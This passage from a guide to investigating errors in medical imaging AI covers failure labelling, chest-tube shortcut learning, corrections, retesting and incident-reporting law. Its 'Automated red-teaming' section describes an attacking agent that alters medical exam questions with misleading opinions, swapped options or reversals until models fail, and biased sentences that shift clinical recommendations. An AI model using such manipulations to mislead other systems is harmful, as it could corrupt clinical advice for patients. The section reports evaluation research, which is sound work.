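*Beyond Classification Accuracy* (Jing, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used similar labels to explain why models fail. Neurologists classified 100 wrong answers to questions about brain scans and patient records. They labelled 51% as reasoning failures, in which the model identified the key findings but combined them incorrectly, and 27% as perceptual failures. The paper treats these labels as root causes and concludes that reasoning is the main bottleneck. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, stress perceptual errors, especially missed findings.

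The two results don't necessarily conflict. The neurology cases came with notes and histories, so a model could copy a key finding from the text without detecting it on the scan. Its answer would then look like good perception followed by bad reasoning. *Radiology's Last Exam* gave models no history to copy from. The error label also depends on what the model wrote, and a model can leave out a finding that influenced its answer or mention one that didn't.

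A label of this kind describes an answer, which is useful for sorting errors and choosing which to investigate first. To identify the cause, the investigator needs an experiment in which a perceptual error and a reasoning error would lead to different results. One option is to replace the image with a correct written description of it. If the model then reaches the right diagnosis, it probably had trouble reading the image. If it still fails, better perception wouldn't have helped. The description should include the normal and irrelevant findings as well, because listing only the important ones does part of the reasoning for the model.

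Suppose that 40 answers are labeled "reasoning failure", and that the model gets 26 of them right in most runs when given a written description of the image (invented figures). The label then identified the wrong stage in about two thirds of the cases. Even for the other 14, "reasoning" wouldn't be a root cause, because it doesn't specify what would have to change in the training or the request.

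Other labels can be tested too. In one of ClinEdge's failure modes, the model stops searching after the first finding and misses a second fracture on the same film. The investigator can cover the first fracture and ask again. If the model now reports the second fracture, the first was interfering. If it still reports nothing, it probably can't detect the second. Datta and colleagues attribute one of GPT-5's errors to framing. The model had noted two abnormal joints between the bones of a foot but named only one when the request demanded a single diagnosis. Asking for all diagnoses would quickly test that explanation. They describe their patterns as observed tendencies, not established mechanisms.

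### Automated red-teaming

An investigator can also let software choose the changes. ModelAuditor does this with images, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) does it with text. The study, first posted in August 2025, tested 15 language models on written cases without images. It appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026). The journal version, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, keeps the central claim that models that do well on fixed tests remain vulnerable when the test adapts to them.

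For the main experiment, the team took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and let another model, the attacking agent, alter them. The agent could add irrelevant details, insert a misleading opinion, offer more options, replace the correct option with "none of the above", reverse the question, or make a measurement physically impossible. It tried a different alteration each round until the model made an error, for up to five rounds. The model made an error on 94% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

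That figure depends heavily on the procedure. If each alteration had a 43% chance of causing an error, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.57⁵ = 94% of the questions would produce at least one error in five rounds. The real chance per round was probably higher, because most models reached high failure rates within three rounds. Because the test starts only from correct answers, random variation can only make the results worse. Asking the same question five times without altering it would show how much of the 94% comes from this variation.

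Some alterations are also much less realistic than others. Reversing a question, so that the model has to pick every wrong treatment, caused the most failures (60% on average), but doctors rarely ask such questions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the unrealistic tests as a way to find out whether a model understands the medicine. Two physicians judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, but only 86% of those with extra options.

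In a second experiment, the agent altered each of 192 open-ended cases only once, which avoids the problem of repeated attempts. The six best models still failed more than 70% of the time. But the agent had first picked something the model did correctly and designed the change to undo it, so this isn't the failure rate for ordinary questions either. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, which found 20.1% of responses inappropriate, 80 people wrote the prompts and tested older models. The gap between 20.1% and 94% comes far more from the cases and the scoring than from any difference between the models.

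Two of the tests on text models are directly relevant to radiology. Adding one sentence with a biased suggestion to a clinical note changed the recommendation in 81% of cases, and changing the patient's stated ethnicity, housing, gender or income did so in 24%. An investigator could adapt the first test to a vision-language model by adding a colleague's wrong opinion to the request, and the second by changing a printed detail on the film. Pan and colleagues list medical models that read images as a priority for future work.

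To turn such a search into a confirmatory test, the investigator stops the agent, keeps the kind of alteration that worked, and writes down exactly how to apply it. The investigator then applies it once to each of a new set of ordinary cases, whether or not the model reads them correctly, and runs the model repeatedly on the unaltered versions for comparison.

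## Correcting the fault, retesting and reporting

The right correction depends on the cause and on who has to make it. A developer can retrain the model, but a hospital with black-box access can only change what goes into the model, change what staff do with the output, or stop using the product.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Developer's options | Hospital's options | Main cost |
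|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or damaged input | Make the software reject unsuitable files | Repair the routing or processing | A new check after every equipment change |
| Unsuitable operating point | Change the default | Set a local one, if the product allows it | More false alarms or more misses |
| Reliance on printed marks | Retrain with varied marks | Standardise the marks, or submit copies without them | The processing may leave traces of its own |
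| Reliance on a tube or other sign of treatment | Add, reweight or outline training cases | Have a person review the affected cases early | Expert labelling, or readers' time |
| Failure on a recognisable kind of case | Add such cases, or narrow the intended use | Send those patients through another pathway | Possibly worse care for those patients |
| Severe errors with no workable correction | Suspend the product | Withdraw it | Loss of whatever benefit it brought |

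Changing the operating point is the simplest of these corrections and can restore sensitivity after a model moves to another hospital, as in the hip-fracture study. It is a poor remedy for a shortcut, because the model goes on using the shortcut. In an invented example, a model that relies on chest tubes detects 54% of untreated pneumothoraces and flags 6% of healthy lungs. Lowering the operating point raises these figures to 80% and 20%. In an emergency department with 50 untreated pneumothoraces among 1,000 films, the change would find 13 more of them and add 133 false alarms.

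Liu and colleagues suggest standardising the position of side markers, or removing them from the image and storing the information digitally. Radiologists still need to know left from right, so the hospital should remove the marker only from the copy that goes to the model. Before doing so, it should test the model on ordinary films with the markers removed, since the developer probably never trained it on images without markers.

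Excluding a kind of case works only if staff can recognise it before the model reads the film. A radiographer can spot a deformed hip and send the patient elsewhere, but nobody can exclude untreated pneumothoraces this way, because the model is used to find them. Even when exclusion is possible, Liu and colleagues warn that it may legitimise a two-tier system in which some groups get worse care. A hospital that excludes patients with deformed hips from a fast-track service should therefore have a person read their films just as quickly.

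Human review helps only if it comes soon enough. If a product only reorders the queue, a radiologist will eventually read every film, but a pneumothorax with a low score may wait longer than it would have without the software. At one Munich hospital without AI assistance, films showing a pneumothorax already waited an average of an hour and a half for a report. Limiting how long any film can wait would reduce the harm from added delays, but it would also lose some of the time the product saves.

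Liu and colleagues also describe hard-stop thresholds, minimum performance levels agreed in advance, below which a hospital withdraws the model immediately. These prevent long arguments while patients are at risk, but a threshold based on few cases will sometimes be crossed by chance. If a hospital sees 20 pneumothoraces a month and stops whenever the model finds fewer than 16, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% has about a 4% chance of failing in any month and about a 40% chance of failing at least once in a year. Sudden withdrawal can also do harm, especially where staff have reorganised their work around the product. Stogiannos and colleagues add that, after withdrawal, the hospital must secure any data stored in the tool and close the vendor's access to new patient data.

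### Outlining the disease in the training images

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), a team from the Munich hospital and Siemens Healthineers, made the best-known attempt to train a model not to use chest tubes as a shortcut. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, they reasoned that a label for the whole image lets a network use anything in the image, and that a tube would help it much less if it also had to draw the edge of the collapsed lung.

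Annotators outlined each pneumothorax on the training films, but not the tubes, and expert radiologists checked the outlines. The network had two parts, one that learned to draw the edge of the lung and one that calculated a score for the whole film. The team compared it with CheXNet and two intermediate prototypes on 3,062 films of patients lying down. Of these, 677 showed a pneumothorax on one side, 83 on both sides and 2,302 on neither. Tubes appeared on 74.9% of the films with a one-sided pneumothorax and 12.7% of those with none.

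| Model | Training films | Films with pneumothorax | Share of these outlined | AUC, one-sided pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | 112,120 | 2,793 | 0% | at most 0.778 |
| Algorithm 0 | 297,541 | 4,992 | 0% | at most 0.778 |
| Algorithm 1 | 112,120 | 4,992 | 47% | 0.726 |
| Algorithm 2 | 75,067 | 3,993 | 100% | 0.877 |

The final model did best with the fewest films. It also depended less on tubes. The next table compares films showing a pneumothorax with all films showing none.

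| Pneumothorax films | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| Difference | 0.166 | 0.061 |

The hardest test was telling untreated pneumothoraces from healthy lungs with a chest tube. Algorithm 1 did no better than guessing. Algorithm 2 did significantly better than Algorithm 1 on pneumothoraces deeper than 1 cm. It still relied somewhat on tubes, mostly for smaller pneumothoraces, and Rueckel and colleagues suggest this was because annotators could outline only those that were large enough.

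The team credits the outlines for the improvement, but comparing Algorithm 1 with Algorithm 2 can't separate the effect of the outlines from that of the other changes. Algorithm 1 had outlines for nearly half of its positive films and still scored below the best model without any. Between the two algorithms, the team outlined the remaining positives, dropped those that only software had labelled, and added films from various clinical sites. Any of these changes could have helped. To isolate the effect of the outlines, the team would have had to train the final network on the same films with and without them.

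The new training films included some from the hospital that supplied the test set. Rueckel and colleagues think these were too few to matter much, at 3.38% of the training set. But they had set aside half of the hospital's pneumothorax films for training, up to 766, which could be as much as 19% of the positive films. They also describe dividing the images rather than the patients, so one patient's films may be in both the training and test sets. The model does rely less on tubes at this hospital, but the size of the drop elsewhere is uncertain.

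One advantage of outlining over balancing the tubes in the training data is that nobody has to know what the shortcut is. Rueckel and colleagues hope it also suppresses confounders no one has noticed, but they did not test this.

### Newer attempts

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a clinician named the chest tube as a likely shortcut and a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, did the engineering. CXR14 has no tube labels for most films, so the agent trained a tube detector on a small labelled set and used its predictions as labels for the rest. It then balanced the four combinations of tube and pneumothorax, and penalised the network whenever the tube could be detected from its internal numbers.

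The share of false alarms that fell on films with a tube dropped from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if tubes played no role. On films without a tube, the AUC rose in all five test collections. It rose from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on films from Nagoya in Japan. This is fairly good evidence that the correction carried over to other hospitals. The gain on a third collection, SIIM-ACR, from 0.817 to 0.861, is weaker evidence of this because, as Rueckel and colleagues note, the SIIM films they used came from CXR14, the source of the model's training films. The results also depend on the tube detector, whose errors may differ from one hospital to another.

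At its default operating point, the corrected model detected 68% of pneumothoraces without a tube and 55% of those with one. The team may have over-corrected, so that a tube now lowers the score, or drainage may have made the treated pneumothoraces smaller and harder to detect. Erasing the tube from the missed films would help distinguish these explanations, because the score should rise only if the tube was lowering it. The agent's user guide lists patients who already have a tube among those for whom nobody has validated the model.

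Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, leave the network alone and correct its scores. In their training data, 75% of the films with a pneumothorax showed a tube and 75% of the others did not, so a network learns to start from a high probability when it detects a tube and a low one when it doesn't. If π is the share of films with the disease in one of these groups, a score r can be converted to what it would have been at a common share π\*:

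r′ = (π\*/π)r / [(π\*/π)r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π))(1 − r)].

If π\* = 0.5, and π is 0.75 for films with a tube and 0.25 for films without, the score for a healthy lung with a tube drops from 0.60 to 0.33, and the score for an untreated pneumothorax rises from 0.40 to 0.67. In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a correction curve for each group on separate films, weighted so that disease is equally common in both groups.

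On CheXpert, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.23 on the hard comparison (untreated pneumothoraces against healthy lungs with a tube), meaning that it usually scored the healthy lungs higher for pneumothorax. The correction raised this to 0.73 and lowered the AUC on the easy comparison (treated pneumothoraces against healthy lungs without a tube) from 0.995 to 0.73. It overcorrected two foundation models. MedSigLIP's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.87 on the hard comparison and fell from 0.89 to 0.76 on the easy one, so a tube now lowered the model's score for pneumothorax.

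A hospital could in principle apply this correction to a commercial product that displays its scores, but it would need to know whether each film shows a tube. The benefit is also narrower than the figures suggest, because a correction of this kind normally keeps the order of films within each group, so the model gets no better at telling an untreated pneumothorax from a healthy lung without a tube. In an emergency department where almost nobody has a tube, the correction amounts to lowering the operating point. The test sets held only 100 films each, and Kina and Petersen describe no test at a hospital outside the training collection.

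Replacing the network with a newer design does not reliably fix the fault. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites tests across four public collections in which no design was consistently robust to a change of data source. Retraining on generated images, as in *RoentMod*, improved performance on most but not all findings at other hospitals.

### Retesting the corrected system

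The developer should first run the misread film through the corrected model, but a correct answer proves little. The developer may have added that film to the training set, and even if not, retraining from a different random start changes some borderline answers. The developer should therefore also retrain the model on the unchanged data for comparison. In an invented example, the corrected model finds 27 of the 46 untreated pneumothoraces that the old model missed, and the model retrained on unchanged data finds 8. The correction then accounts for about 19 of the 27.

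The main test needs new cases of the same kind. A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who tries 20 corrections on it and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by letting the agent try up to 30 changes on separate validation films and using the test set only at the end.

The retest also has to cover ordinary cases and the opposite error. The benchmark by Rudolph and colleagues, which scores pneumothorax detection separately with and without tubes, is a useful example. The table uses invented figures to show how many films out of 100 in each group an old model and two corrected versions might flag.

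| Films | Old model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 90 | 80 | 58 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 54 | 76 | 80 |
| Healthy, tube | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Healthy, no tube | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Version A is the safer choice, although version B does better on the original fault. Version B finds more untreated pneumothoraces and raises fewer false alarms over tubes, but it misses 42 of 100 pneumothoraces in patients who have a tube. Such a patient may have a blocked drain and a lung that is collapsing again. A paired test with pasted tubes would show whether over-correction could explain version B's misses.

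Both versions should read the same ordinary films as the old model. The hospital then has to run a smaller retest on its own films, because retraining can shift all the scores and make the old operating point unsuitable.

### Closing the investigation

An investigator can close a case as explained when a confirmatory test has shown that the model depends on the suspected feature, the effect is large enough to account for the error, and the obvious rival explanations have failed their own tests. To establish the full root cause, the investigator also needs evidence that the association exists in the training data and evidence of the practice that produced it. A successful retest supports the explanation but can't replace this evidence, because a remedy such as adding training cases may work for several reasons.

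"Partly explained" is the right verdict when the feature accounts for only some of the gap, or when the feature's origin is unknown. Most hospital investigations of commercial products will end with this verdict. It should specify what remains unexplained.

If the tests rule out every hypothesis, or were too small to decide, the case is unexplained. Six of the ten errors in the hip-fracture audit had no obvious feature in common and would count as unexplained. An unexplained case can be closed, but someone should record what would reopen it, such as a third similar miss within a year. Whether the product stays in use is a separate decision, because a well-understood fault may be harmless and a severe, frequent error may justify withdrawing the product before anyone knows the cause.

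### What to write down

Liu and colleagues ask for a summary report containing the materials collected, the risk analysis, the datasets, the test results, the plans for reducing risk and the final decisions. For a single misread image, the record should also hold the exact file, the software version, the score, the operating point, the reference diagnosis and the evidence for it. Every hypothesis needs a date, so that a reader can see which ones came before the results. A log for a missed pneumothorax might look like this, with invented results:

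| Hypothesis | Test | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong film reached the model | Displayed the saved input | Right film, edge of the lung visible | Refuted |
| Monitoring leads lower the score | Erased leads on 40 films | Average change 0.00 (interval −0.02 to 0.02) | Refuted |
| Skin folds hide the edge | Compared 9 films with a fold and 9 without | Difference 11 points (interval −35 to 57) | Undecided |
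| The model relies on tubes | Added a tube or a control line to 100 films | 24 more detected with the tube | Confirmed |
| Repeat imaging taught it to | Needs the training data | Vendor declined | Untested |

Reporting the refuted hypotheses saves the next investigator from testing them again. Stogiannos and colleagues blame unreported failures for this kind of repetition in radiology AI. The confidence intervals matter as much as the conclusions, because neither the leads nor the skin folds had a significant effect, but only the interval for the leads rules out a meaningful one.

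### Legal duties when a device errs

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and Great Britain requires manufacturers to investigate reportable incidents. The deadlines below come from the US rule on medical device reporting (21 CFR Part 803), the EU Medical Device Regulation, and the British regulations on post-market surveillance that took effect in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

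| Place | Manufacturer must report | Hospital's part |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Within 30 days: deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated. Within 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm | Within 10 working days, report deaths to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer |
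| European Union | Within 15 days: serious incidents. Within 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 for a serious public health threat | Depends on national law |
| Great Britain | The same periods as in the EU | Staff can report through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme |

A missed pneumothorax can fall under these rules even though the software never touches the patient, because the US rule covers devices that may have contributed to an injury and the EU rule covers indirect harm. Manufacturers can file an initial report and complete it later, so they don't need to find the root cause within 15 days. Liu and colleagues urge hospitals to report near misses too, because another hospital may not have a radiologist who would catch the same error.

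EU and British law also require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. Stogiannos and colleagues cite an FDA approach that calls for monitoring software in real use, and add that vendors do not always do this monitoring.

The EU's AI Act will add further duties, but later than planned because of an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act's requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) puts the delay at 12 months for devices that need an outside body's assessment. The Omnibus also limits some of the Act's requirements where device law already protects patients equally well, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that a separate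 proposal from December 2025 would go further and make device law the primary framework. These changes do not postpone the incident reports that device law already requires.

Products on the market before August 2028 come under the new requirements only if their design changes significantly after that date, with a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities. Retraining a model to remove a shortcut might count as such a change, in which case a manufacturer could face more paperwork for correcting an old product than for leaving it alone.

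None of these laws gives a hospital a general right to a product's training data. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets regulators, but not the hospitals using the products, obtain the training data for high-risk systems. A hospital's best opportunity to negotiate for information and testing access is before it signs the purchase contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. Liu and colleagues think developers should provide a written description of the training data and a way to run the product on new cases. The contract could also require the vendor to keep old versions available for testing, display scores as well as verdicts, and answer questions about how often a suspected feature appears in the training set.
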